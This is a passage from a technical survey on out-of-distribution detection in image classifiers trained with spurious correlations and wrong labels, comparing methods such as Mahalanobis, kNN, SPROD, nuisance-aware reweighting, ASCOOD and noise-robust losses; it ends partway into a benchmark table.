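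CLIP also has spurious correlations. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes links between objects and backgrounds, such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water, as a dominant source of spurious correlations in vision-language models. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP correctly classified 92.0% of waterbirds on water but only 50.7% of those on land. DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, correctly classified 99.4% on water and 96.7% on land. Removing selected components from CLIP raised its accuracy on land to 74.6% but lowered it on water to 81.4%.

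Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on the background because, as *Concept Regions Matter* points out, it also falls when a model confuses similar classes. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model detects out-of-distribution images. In the 2024 comparison of six models, CLIP had by far the lowest accuracy on waterbirds on land, yet detectors built on CLIP are among the best on Waterbirds. A model can confuse two kinds of bird because of the background and still represent a bird very differently from an empty lake.

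### The ranking under label noise

Feature-based scores also perform best when the training labels are wrong. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ranked their 20 detectors by total AUROC over all the label sets. The Gram score came first, followed by Mahalanobis, ViM, a multi-layer version of Mahalanobis, and kNN. Energy was tenth and MSP seventeenth. Only the top five reached 90% on any noisy label set.

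The table compares clean labels with real label noise. Values are percentages for the best of the 18 classifiers trained on each label set.

| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 94.5 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
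| ViM | 95.7 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 75.3 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| kNN | 93.6 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| MSP | 91.3 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 66.0 |

A score can rank high under label noise without being more robust to it. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis lost 9.3 points and MSP lost 8.9, so Mahalanobis stayed ahead only because it started higher. On Clothing1M, Mahalanobis and kNN were much more robust than MSP, losing no points while MSP lost more than 11.

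Humblot-Renaux and colleagues attribute the advantage to the weaker link between distances and the classifier's predictions. A misclassified landbird may still lie close to other landbirds in feature space. The four scores that best separated ID errors from OOD inputs were also the top four in the ranking, where kNN came fifth.

The top score's performance depends heavily on the network architecture. The Gram score and the multi-layer Mahalanobis score worked best on ResNet-18, but they often had an AUROC below 50% on the MLP-Mixer and the compact transformer. The ranking doesn't show this because it uses the best classifier for each label set. Both scores use features from several depths of the network, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues don't explain why this fails on the other two architectures. Anyone using either score should first test it on the network they plan to deploy.

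A feature-based score can also do poorly. SHE, which compares an input's features with the average features of the predicted class, came only eleventh. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that this is because a class average is a crude summary when noisy labels make the features more varied, and because SHE computes that average only from correctly classified images, which are few when the classifier is poor.

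Common adjustments to output-based scores didn't close the gap. Choosing the softmax temperature to fit ID validation labels made MSP worse. ODIN's small change to the pixels didn't help, and as the noise rate rose, automatic tuning became more likely to switch it off.

A score that works well with spurious correlations may not work well with wrong labels, and vice versa. GradNorm, which measures the size of the last layer's gradients, had the highest AUROC of the 11 baselines on the 100 ImageNet classes (85.2%) but ranked 19th of 20 in the label-noise study. The Gram score, which ranked first in that study, was not included in the 2025 benchmark of spurious correlations.

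### What wrong labels do to a distance

Wrong labels can distort both the features learned during training and the class statistics that a distance score uses. Freezing a pretrained network keeps wrong labels from distorting the features. Al Azad and Ibrahim argue that OOD detection needs features that set unfamiliar inputs apart, whereas methods for noisy labels mostly aim to correct the class probabilities.

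With frozen features, kNN also avoids the second problem, because it measures distances to training pictures without using their labels. With k fixed, its scores, and therefore its AUROC, are the same at noise rates of 0% and 40%, although the classifier will make more mistakes at 40%.

The correlation rate can still affect kNN because it determines which pictures are in the training set. In the Waterbirds set with r = 0.9 that Zohrabi and colleagues used, the smallest group had 111 pictures. A test picture from that group has few close neighbours, so if k is 50, the 50th nearest may be a rather different picture.

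Mahalanobis does use the labels. Suppose K classes are equally common and have true mean features $\mu_i$ with overall mean $\bar\mu$. Uniform noise leaves a share $1-\eta$ of the images in their own class and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The images labelled $i$ then have the mean

$$m_i = (1-\eta)\,\mu_i + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mu_j$$

Since the sum equals $K\bar\mu - \mu_i$, this simplifies to

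$$m_i - \bar\mu = \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)(\mu_i-\bar\mu)$$

With ten classes and 40% uniform label noise, each class mean is only 0.56 times as far from the overall mean as it would be with clean labels. The noise shrinks the differences between class probabilities by the same factor.

The estimated covariance within classes also grows, from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma + (1-c^2)B$, where $B$ is the covariance matrix of the true class means and $c$ is the factor in brackets. In the ten-class example, this adds 69% of $B$. The larger covariance makes the score less sensitive to deviations in the directions that separate the classes.

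In a two-class example with invented numbers, the first feature has mean 3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds, and the second has mean 0 for both. Each has variance 1 within a class. With 20% uniform label noise, the estimated means of the first feature move to 1.8 and −1.8, and its estimated variance rises to 6.76. The table gives squared Mahalanobis distances to the closest class.

| Input (first feature, second feature) | Clean labels | 20% noise |
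|---|---|---|
| Typical waterbird (3, 0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar input between the classes (0, 0) | 9 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar input with an unusual second feature (3, 4) | 16 | 16.2 |

With clean labels, a threshold of about 6 accepts 95% of the birds and flags both unfamiliar inputs. With noisy labels, the input between the classes has a squared distance below the birds' average of 1.4, so the detector can't flag it without flagging most birds. The other unfamiliar input is as easy to detect as it was with clean labels.

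Noisy statistics should therefore do little harm when OOD inputs differ from all the classes in some further way, as house numbers differ from animals, but much more when OOD inputs fall between the classes, as the bald men did. No one appears to have tested this prediction on training data with both spurious correlations and wrong labels.

### Fitting the score with clean or noisy labels

A developer with a small set of carefully checked labels might want to compute the class statistics from those alone. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried this with the six detectors that use labels during set-up, comparing a clean validation set with the full noisy training set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that meant 1,000 images with clean labels against 50,000 with noisy ones.

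The Mahalanobis scores did better with the noisy training set, even when more than 30% of its labels were wrong. OpenMax, which uses distances between logits, also did better with the noisy set. SHE showed no significant difference. The Gram score did slightly better with the clean images, possibly because it records the range of values in each class, and a few mislabelled images can greatly widen that range.

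The size of the covariance matrix helps explain why Mahalanobis did better with many noisily labeled images than with a few cleanly labeled ones. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. A thousand images are too few to estimate it well, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors. Fifty thousand are enough, and as the example shows, label noise distorts the result only in the directions that separate the classes. A team without clean labels can therefore still use Mahalanobis.

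### Where distance scores fail

kNN fails most clearly on CelebA. With ResNet-50 features, it separated portraits from house numbers and scenes with an AUROC of 100%, but reached only 54.5% on bald men. Changing the network didn't help, as eight of the other networks gave kNN between 43.4% and 56.4% on bald men.

A distance adds up differences over all features, so a small but decisive difference can have little effect on the total. Suppose a network has 2,048 independent features, each with variance 1, and baldness shifts just one of them by five standard deviations. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of almost 100%. The Mahalanobis distance over all 2,048 would have an AUROC of about 61%, because ordinary variation in pose, lighting and clothing outweighs the shift. The measured AUROC was 57.8%. An empty lake is easier to detect than a bald man because removing the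 bird changes many features at once.

The test is also questionable. A bald man does not have blond hair, so "non-blond" is arguably the right label for him and not a mistake that a detector should catch. Most men in the training set are non-blond, so the classifier is probably more confident about a bald man than about a blond man or a dark-haired woman, which could also explain why MSP fell below 50%.

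The 100 ImageNet classes show a different weakness, which is that pretraining can build a spurious correlation into the features. If the network learned to associate bird feeders with hummingbirds, a picture of a feeder alone may lie close to the hummingbird pictures in feature space. Freezing the network keeps flaws in the new training set from affecting the features, but it doesn't remove flaws learned during pretraining.

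## Methods that restore detection under spurious correlations

A distance score on frozen features detects most empty lakes but misses harder cases such as bald men. Three methods address the spurious correlation itself. SPROD gives minority groups their own reference points and needs no retraining. Nuisance-aware training breaks the link between background and label but requires information about the background. Outlier synthesis trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on damaged copies of its own training images. All three have improved detection on Waterbirds, but results on CelebA are weaker and harder to interpret.

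### SPROD: separate prototypes for minority groups

Zohrabi and colleagues built SPROD (Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement) on prototypes, which are average feature vectors. It takes features from a frozen network, scales them to length one and works in three stages:

1. Average the training images of each class to get one prototype per class.
2. Assign every training image to the class with the nearest prototype. Within each labelled class, average the correctly assigned images separately from those assigned to each other class.
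3. Within each class, move every image to the nearest of that class's new prototypes and recompute the averages.

The detection score is the negative distance from the test input's scaled feature vector $z$ to the nearest prototype of any class:

$$S_{\text{SPROD}}(x) = -\min_{p} \lVert z - p \rVert$$

Stage 2 borrows the idea from Just Train Twice that a biased classifier's mistakes reveal the minority groups. If an image labelled "waterbird" lies closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird, its background is probably land. Stage 3 catches minority images that stage 2 classified correctly and therefore averaged with the majority. SPROD needs class labels but no group labels, OOD examples or tuning.

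An example with two features shows why this helps. The first feature is 1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds and 0 for empty scenes. The second is 1.5 for water backgrounds and −1.5 for land backgrounds. The example ignores variation within groups and the scaling to length one. At r = 0.9, the class prototypes are (1, 1.2) and (−1, −1.2). A waterbird on land, at (1, −1.5), is closer to the landbird prototype than to the waterbird prototype, so stage 2 puts it in a separate group.

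| Input | Distance, one prototype per class | Distance after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.30 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.02 | 0 |
| Lake with no bird | 1.04 | 1.00 |

With one prototype per class, the lake is closer to its nearest prototype than the waterbird on land is. Refinement reverses this order by placing a prototype among the minority birds, which hardly changes the lake's distance.

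### How much SPROD gains

With ResNet-50, SPROD reached an average AUROC of 85.0% over the five benchmark datasets, compared with 80.3% for kNN. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Dataset | SPROD | kNN | Best of the 11 other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 (kNN) |
| CelebA | 61.6 | 54.5 | 57.8 (Mahalanobis) |
| UrbanCars | 97.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 (Mahalanobis) |
| Animals (24 classes) | 82.1 | 79.7 | 81.9 (relative Mahalanobis) |
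| ImageNet (100 classes) | 85.3 | 77.4 | 85.2 (GradNorm) |

Compared with the best other score on each dataset, SPROD gained 5.6 points on UrbanCars, 3.8 on CelebA and at most 0.2 on the rest. Its high average comes mainly from consistency, since every other score does poorly on at least one dataset. SPROD's average over the five datasets was also 2.2 to 6.0 points above that of the best other score with each of the ten networks that Zohrabi and colleagues tried.

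UrbanCars suits SPROD because it has six minority groups, two with only ten images each. With two classes, SPROD creates at most two prototypes per class, so it can't give each of the eight groups its own. It still improves detection on UrbanCars, which shows that a rough split can be enough to help.

The gain over kNN on the ImageNet classes probably has another cause. Zohrabi and colleagues note that most spurious features in that test belong to a single class. For example, no other class shares the feeders seen in hummingbird images. Stage 2 looks for images that share a spurious feature with another class, and this test has few of them.

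It is also unclear how much the refinement adds. Zohrabi and colleagues tested each stage on Waterbirds and found that the simple class averages from stage 1 were competitive, especially at r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, all three versions did worse, but the full method declined least. They show these results only as charts, and they did not run the same test on UrbanCars, where the full method gained most.

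SPROD is still a poor detector on CelebA. The dataset's wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason, because kNN ignores labels and did even worse. Both methods detected bald men better with a small sample of the training images than with all of them.

### What wrong labels would do to SPROD

No published experiment appears to have tested SPROD with added label noise, so the numbers here are calculated. In a training set with two equally common classes, r = 0.9 and 20% uniform noise, 800 of every 1,000 images labelled "waterbird" would really show waterbirds, 720 on water and 80 on land. The other 200 would show landbirds, 180 on land and 20 on water.

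In the two-feature example, the stage 1 prototypes still sort these images by background. The misclassified group therefore contains the 260 images on land, of which 80 are true minority examples and 180 are mislabelled. Stage 3 doesn't separate the two kinds, because both are closer to this group's average than to the average of the images on water.

Wrong labels do not in themselves harm detection, because SPROD uses the nearest prototype of any class. A prototype in the middle of the landbirds on land would cause classification errors if it were labeled "waterbird", but the landbirds near it would still be recognized as in-distribution.

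Averaging two kinds of bird causes the harm. The mixed prototype lies at −0.38 on the first feature, close to the empty scenes at 0 and far from the waterbirds at 1. The table shows the distance to the nearest prototype at several noise rates. The last column shows this distance with a third feature that is 2 for any picture of a bird and 0 for an empty scene.

| Noise rate η | Minority and mislabelled images in the group | Waterbird on land | Empty scene | Empty scene, with the third feature |
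|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 and 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 2% | 98 and 18 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.12 |
| 5% | 95 and 45 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.03 |
| 10% | 90 and 90 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 80 and 180 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 2.04 |

With only two features, the empty scene looks more familiar than the minority bird once η exceeds 3.6%. At η = 10%, the group contains equal numbers of minority and mislabelled images, and its prototype coincides with the empty scene.

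With the third feature, the empty scene always stays further away than the minority bird, although the margin shrinks from 2.24 to 0.65 at 20% noise. Frozen ImageNet features already carry much information about birds, so noise may do SPROD little harm on Waterbirds. As with the Mahalanobis score, noise should do more harm when OOD inputs lie between the classes. A developer who expects many wrong labels could use kNN instead.

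### Nuisance-aware training: reweighting the examples

Zhang and Ranganath change the training of the classifier. They call the background a nuisance, $z$, and give each training example with label $y$ the weight

$$w(y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

With equally common classes and r = 0.9, each majority example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each minority example gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each of the four groups then has a quarter of the total weight, so the background no longer predicts the label. In the earlier worked example, an ideal classifier trained this way would give the empty lake a confidence of 0.50 instead of 0.90, and would give both waterbirds 0.88.

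Reweighting makes training noisier because, at r = 0.9, a tenth of the images carry half of the weight. By the usual formula for weighted averages, the effective sample size is $4r(1-r)$ times the real one, or 36% of it at r = 0.9 and 19% at r = 0.95. Reweighting also can't help if a combination of class and background is missing from the training set.

The IRM and GroupDRO runs discussed earlier did not help because their environments left the link between background and label unchanged. Reweighting removes that link and can do so with a single training set. Zhang and Ranganath add that GroupDRO could fall short for detection even with the right groups. Output-based detection works best when confidence is high on all ID inputs, but once GroupDRO can't improve the worst group any further, nothing raises confidence on the other groups.

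Reweighting improved detection with the energy score by about five points on Waterbirds at r = 0.7. The charts show that it also generally improved detection with the other output-based scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits.

### Removing the background from the features

Reweighting changes how the classifier uses the background, but the features still contain it. That matters for the Mahalanobis score, which measures all of them. Zhang and Ranganath therefore add a penalty on the mutual information between the background and the features $\phi(x)$ combined with the label:

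$$I(z;\, \phi(x), y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z \mid \phi(x), y)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The average is over the reweighted data. A second network, the critic, estimates the numerator by predicting the background from the features and the label. The penalty grows as the critic's predictions improve.

The penalty has to include the label, as a small example in the paper shows. ID inputs consist of a class value $y$ and a background value $z$, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. OOD inputs have the same backgrounds but class values between −1 and 0. One possible representation adds $y$ and $z$ and subtracts 1 if the sum exceeds 1. On ID data, this number is independent of $z$, yet half of the OOD inputs fall within the ID range. Keeping only $y$ would separate ID from OOD inputs perfectly. A penalty that includes the label rules out the first representation because $z$ can be computed from it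 and $y$.

The table shows the effect of each step on Waterbirds at r = 0.9, with values in per cent. Accuracy is measured on a test set without the correlation. The second column gives the AUROC for predicting the background from the features, and the last two give the AUROC for detecting house numbers, which are non-spurious OOD inputs.

| Training | Accuracy | Background from features | MSP, house numbers | Mahalanobis, house numbers |
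|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.4 | 93.5 | 91.5 | 99.0 |
| Reweighting | 90.9 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| Reweighting and penalty | 90.0 | 74.5 | 69.8 | 100.0 |

Reweighting left almost all of the background information in the features, and the penalty removed only part of it. The penalty also made MSP much worse, which Zhang and Ranganath attribute to optimisation difficulties. The choice of training therefore depends on the score. Reweighting alone suits an output-based score, while reweighting with the penalty suits a feature-based one. For spurious inputs, the combination improved the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds, but the results on CelebA at r = 0.9 varied too much to judge.

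Even with the penalty, nuisance-aware training had a lower AUROC on Waterbirds than SPROD, which uses frozen features. In their comparison, Zohrabi and colleagues put nuisance-aware training with the Mahalanobis score below 90%, a figure they read from charts, while SPROD reached 98.3% with a frozen ResNet-18. The two studies used different versions of the dataset, and the nuisance-aware network was fine-tuned on flawed data, so the gap can't be attributed to SPROD's refinement alone.

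### A test with both flaws

Zhang and Ranganath's coloured digits combine a spurious correlation with something very close to label noise. The digit matches the label in only 75% of the examples, so in effect a quarter of the labels are wrong. The colour matches the label in 70% or 90% of the examples. The test shows how the method behaves when both flaws are present, but not how the damage grows with noise, because the noise rate did not vary.

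At r = 0.9, colour predicted the recorded label better than the digit did, and the ERM model relied on colour. Its accuracy on test data without the correlation was 48.9%, no better than chance. Reweighting raised accuracy to 75.9%, about the highest possible from the digit alone. It also improved the detection of unfamiliar digits with MSP, but not with the energy score.

The penalty made the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting blue digits, which have an unfamiliar colour. AUROC fell from 99.9% to 92.3% at r = 0.9 and from 99.5% to 65.0% at r = 0.7, where results varied widely between runs. Zhang and Ranganath explain that each labelled class contains both digits, so a Gaussian fitted to the class is densest in the empty space between two clusters. The mixed prototype in the SPROD calculation has the same problem.

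Reweighting may work less well with ordinary annotation errors. In these digits, the colour follows the recorded label, so a wrong label is no more likely in a minority example than in a majority one. In most photographs, however, the background follows the true class, so a mislabelled majority image looks like a minority example. With r = 0.9 and 10% uniform noise, the weights computed from the recorded labels would be 0.61 for examples that appear to follow the correlation and 2.78 for those that appear to go against it. Half of the second group would be mislabelled majority images. The 10% of examples with wrong labels would then carry about 26% of the total weight.

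### When nobody has recorded the background

Nuisance-aware training requires knowing in advance which feature is spurious. If that feature is the background, the outer border of the image can stand in for it. A separate classifier predicts the label from the border alone, and its probabilities replace $p(y \mid z)$ in the weights. On Waterbirds, this worked about as well as using the recorded backgrounds. It would not help with CelebA, where a person's gender cannot be reliably predicted from the border.

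Another option is to find the minority examples without knowing the spurious feature. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applies a fixed change to the training images after training and checks which predictions flip. Predictions for minority examples flip far more often, because the network fits these examples individually instead of through the shared rule. Giving the detected examples more influence in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Kumar did not measure OOD detection. The network also fits mislabelled images individually, so the test would probably flag those too.

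The penalty adds computation during training, because the critic needs retraining after every update of the main network. Reweighting alone adds almost none, and neither step slows down the detector after training.

### Outlier synthesis: training on damaged images

A network can also learn to recognize unfamiliar pictures from examples. Outlier exposure, an older method, adds unrelated photographs to the training set and trains the network to assign them equal probability across all classes. For spurious OOD inputs, the ideal outlier would be a training picture with the bird removed and the background unchanged.

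ASCOOD, which Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, presents in its final form, approximates this without any outside pictures. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, it computes the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels. On Waterbirds, it keeps the largest 10% of the gradient's values and sets the rest to zero. It then adds the result, $G_{\text{inv}}$, to the image with a large factor $\kappa$:

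$$x' = x + \kappa\, G_{\text{inv}}$$

The largest values should fall mostly on the bird, so the change damages the bird more than the background. Adding the gradient rather than subtracting it also tends to raise the logit of the labelled class. The network therefore still classifies the damaged picture as a waterbird, which makes the picture a harder and more useful outlier.

The loss combines the usual classification loss on the original image with a penalty for any departure from equal class probabilities on $x'$. ASCOOD also standardises each feature vector to mean zero and a fixed standard deviation. This gives all vectors the same length, so the network cannot become more confident just by producing longer ones.

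The paper's definition of the penalty doesn't match the gradient given for it. The definition is the divergence of the network's probabilities from equal ones, but the gradient is that of the reverse divergence. The difference matters for confident mistakes. If a two-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.999 for one class, the gradient given in the paper is 0.499, while the penalty as defined has a gradient of only 0.007 and would barely correct the mistake.

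### What ASCOOD achieves

Regmi fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds at r ≈ 0.9 and on CelebA's grey-hair task at r ≈ 0.8. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, on spurious OOD inputs. The two outlier-exposure methods used photographs of cars as outliers.

| Training and score | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, MSP | 77.2 | 82.5 |
| Standard training, ODIN | 84.9 | 71.2 |
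| Outlier exposure | 92.6 | 70.2 |
| Mixture outlier exposure | 88.1 | 74.3 |
| ASCOOD, ODIN | 97.5 | 86.5 |

ASCOOD did best among more than 30 methods on both Waterbirds and CelebA, with almost no loss of accuracy (93.6% against 93.7% on Waterbirds). Its lead on CelebA was small, as CIDER reached 85.4%. Car photographs improved detection on Waterbirds but worsened it on CelebA, where they don't resemble the images of bald men.

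ASCOOD's 20.3-point gain over MSP on Waterbirds comes partly from its use of a different score, ODIN. When ODIN is also used for the baseline, the gain is 12.6 points. ASCOOD's training needs no outside data, but these results also relied on a validation set with OOD images to choose ODIN's settings.

### Does it work by removing the bird?

Regmi compared several ways of making the outliers on Waterbirds. The figures come from Regmi's 2024 version, except the one for shuffling all pixels, which is in the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*.

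| How the outliers were made | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unaltered training images | 79.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 90.8 |
| Shuffling all pixels | 89.3 |
| Shuffling a random 5% of pixels | 96.5 |
| Shuffling the 5% with the largest gradients | 97.4 |
| Subtracting the gradient | 97.0 |
| Adding the gradient | 97.5 |

Shuffling all the pixels destroys the background and lowers the score by about eight points, so keeping the background matters. Locating the bird matters much less. Shuffling a random 5% of pixels leaves the bird recognisable, yet it came within a point of the full method. Most of the benefit seems to come from training against slightly damaged pictures with familiar backgrounds, whether or not the damage falls on the bird.

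The results on CelebA give even less support to the idea of removing invariant features. The 86.5% result came from adding Gaussian noise to the whole portrait rather than to the hair specifically. The gradient method had an AUROC of 84.1%, slightly below CIDER's.

The gradient method is also partly circular, because it uses the network being trained to find the invariant features. If that network relies on water, some of the largest gradients will fall on the water. The outlier would then keep the bird and lose the background, the opposite of what the method intends. ASCOOD starts with a large $\kappa$ of 300 and lowers it to 30 because early gradients are unreliable, but this does not correct a lasting bias. The Waterbirds results suggest that the problem is mild at r = 0.9 with a pretrained network, but nobody appears to have tested higher correlation rates.

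The settings have to be chosen carefully. With $\kappa$ fixed at 10 on Waterbirds, AUROC fell to 90.6%. On CelebA, reducing the noise strength from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered AUROC from 86.5% to 61.8%. Choosing such settings would be difficult without spurious OOD examples to test on.

### Other ways to use the background

Several related methods also use the backgrounds of ID images. KIRBY, as Zohrabi and colleagues describe it, erases the region that most influenced the classification and fills it with background-like content. It then trains a small rejection network on the features of the original and altered images, leaving the main network unchanged. BackMix places different backgrounds behind the object and keeps the label, which weakens the spurious correlation. With the energy score and a different network, it reached an AUROC of 80.6% on Waterbirds.

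*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the features of background regions in ID images as stand-ins for OOD features, without making new images. The network is trained to make these feature vectors shorter, which generally lowers its confidence. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an image generator to produce outliers that stay close to the ID data.

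The best of these methods now score too similarly on Waterbirds to be ranked by it. SPROD reaches 98.3% with a frozen ResNet-18, and ASCOOD reaches 97.5% with a fine-tuned one. Their CelebA results, 61.6% and 86.5%, come from different hair-colour tasks, so they don't show which method is better at detecting images of bald men as out-of-distribution. ASCOOD requires retraining and tuning, while SPROD can use any pretrained network as it is.

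Wrong labels should affect ASCOOD's outliers less than its classifier. An outlier's target is the same whatever the label. In a two-class network whose logits mirror each other, a wrong label only reverses the sign of the gradient, so ASCOOD in effect subtracts the correct gradient instead of adding it. In Regmi's comparison, subtracting the gradient lowered AUROC by half a point. But the classification loss still trains the classifier to fit each wrong label on the original image, and nothing in ASCOOD is designed to prevent that.

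## Training methods that restore detection under wrong labels

Researchers design noisy-label learning methods to stop networks from fitting wrong labels, but the aim is to improve accuracy rather than OOD detection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggested testing these methods on OOD detection next, and two groups have since done so. On CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise, correcting the training loss and then using the kNN score recovers much of the lost detection performance. Results vary more when the wrong labels come from human annotators, and nobody appears to have checked detection on minority groups.

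### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Loss correction builds the pattern of labelling errors into the training loss. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe the errors with a transition matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ has the recorded label $j$. Their forward correction multiplies the network's probabilities by this matrix before comparing them with the recorded label $j$:

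$$\ell_{\text{forward}}(x, j) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} T_{ij}\, p_i(x)$$

The network can then predict the true class, and the matrix accounts for the label errors. In the earlier example, 20% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds had the wrong label. A picture that was certainly a waterbird had an MSP of 0.80, below the 0.875 of a picture that was a landbird with probability 0.90. Forward correction restores the scores to 1 and 0.90, so the waterbird again scores higher.

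The backward correction instead multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by $T^{-1}$. In the example, a picture labelled "waterbird" gets 1.27 times the usual loss for "waterbird" minus 0.27 times the loss for "landbird". Averaged over the labelling errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Patrini and colleagues prove a weaker property for the forward version, that its best classifier is the same as with clean labels, but the forward version did better in their experiments.

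The matrix $T$ is usually unknown, but a network trained on the noisy labels can estimate it, because the recorded-label probabilities for a picture that certainly belongs to class $i$ are row $i$ of $T$. Patrini and colleagues found this estimate to be the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

Forward correction doesn't prevent memorisation of wrong labels. With two classes and 20% uniform noise, the loss on a mislabelled picture is $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$ if the model predicts the true class with certainty, but only $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$ if it memorises the wrong label. Predicting the true class minimises the loss only on average over many similar pictures.

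Pictures in minority groups have few others like them. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that for rare examples, loss correction can, with non-negligible probability, produce more prediction errors than memorising the noisy labels. Suppose three of five nearly identical pictures of a rare bird have the same wrong label. A network that reproduced the labels would give the wrong class a probability of 60%. Forward correction for 20% uniform noise raises this to 67%, because noise at that rate would reduce a probability of 67% to 60%.

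Using a single matrix also assumes that all examples of a class have the same noise rate. This is false in Waterbirds, where only about 2% of landbirds have the wrong label but every meadowlark does. The network therefore still gets the lowest loss by classifying meadowlarks as waterbirds.

### Losses that limit the influence of wrong labels

Robust losses need no transition matrix. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) explains that a loss tolerates uniform noise if its values over all $K$ possible labels always add up to the same constant $C$. If the true class is $y$, the expected loss under uniform noise is

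$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(x,y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\bigl(C-\ell(x,y)\bigr) = \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)\ell(x,y) + \frac{\eta C}{K-1}$$

Suppose a loss adds up to a constant over all $K$ classes, and wrong labels are spread evenly over the incorrect classes. Below a noise rate of $(K-1)/K$, the expected loss on the noisy labels is then an increasing function of the expected loss on clean labels, so the same classifier minimizes both. The mean absolute error, $1 - p_y(x)$, meets the condition because its values add up to $K-1$, but the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, doesn't.

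Robust losses can underfit, however, so practical versions compromise. The generalised cross-entropy, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives it, is

$$L_q(x, y) = \frac{1 - p_y(x)^q}{q}$$

Generalized cross-entropy approaches cross-entropy as its parameter $q$ goes to 0 and equals the mean absolute error at $q = 1$. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes symmetric cross-entropy as a weighted average of cross-entropy and a loss equivalent to the mean absolute error.

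The gradient of $L_q$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y(x)^q$, so a picture has less influence when the network assigns its label a low probability. The table applies this factor to the earlier worked example, where r = 0.9 and the background slightly outweighs the bird.

| Training example | Probability of the recorded label | Gradient factor at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group, correct label | 0.985 | 0.99 |
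| Minority group, correct label | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Minority group, wrong label | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Majority group, wrong label | 0.015 | 0.05 |

The loss removes almost all the influence of the mislabelled majority pictures, as it should. But it also reduces the influence of correctly labelled minority pictures by over 40%, slightly more than it does for mislabelled minority pictures. A network trained with this loss could therefore rely more on the background than one trained with cross-entropy.

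### Sample selection and DivideMix

Sample selection tries to identify the wrong labels and then discards those labels or the whole examples. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, discard only the labels. They first train two networks briefly on all the data and then repeat these steps in every epoch:

1. Fit a mixture of two Gaussians to each network's losses on the training images. The probability that an image belongs to the low-loss Gaussian is its estimated probability $w$ of having a correct label.
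2. Use each network's estimates to divide the data for the other network, so that neither simply confirms its own mistakes. Images with $w$ above a threshold, usually 0.5, keep their labels.
3. Replace each kept label $y$ with a blend, $w y + (1-w)p$, where $p$ is the prediction of the network in training. For the other images, use the average prediction of both networks. Sharpen the results, which makes confident predictions more confident.
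4. Train on mixup blends of all the images.

In the worked example, the losses of correctly labelled majority pictures cluster tightly near zero. The mixture would probably fit one narrow Gaussian to them and a wide one to all the other losses, so even correctly labelled minority pictures would lose their labels.

The new labels would follow the background. A mislabelled waterbird on water would get a nearly correct label. For a waterbird on land, the networks predict "waterbird" with probability 0.45, which sharpening at DivideMix's usual setting lowers to 0.40. DivideMix would therefore correct the majority labels but weaken the minority examples that show that the background is unreliable. This calculation assumes an ideal classifier, and real networks may divide the data differently after their short initial training.

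### A benchmark of seven methods

Mao and colleagues tested whether training methods that keep classifiers accurate despite wrong labels also make them good at OOD detection. They trained classifiers with seven such methods, froze the classifiers and computed the energy score, without using any OOD data for training or tuning. Near-OOD inputs came from the other CIFAR dataset. Far-OOD inputs were house numbers, scenes from two collections, textures and handwritten digits. The table gives results in per cent for CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform label noise.

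| Method | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
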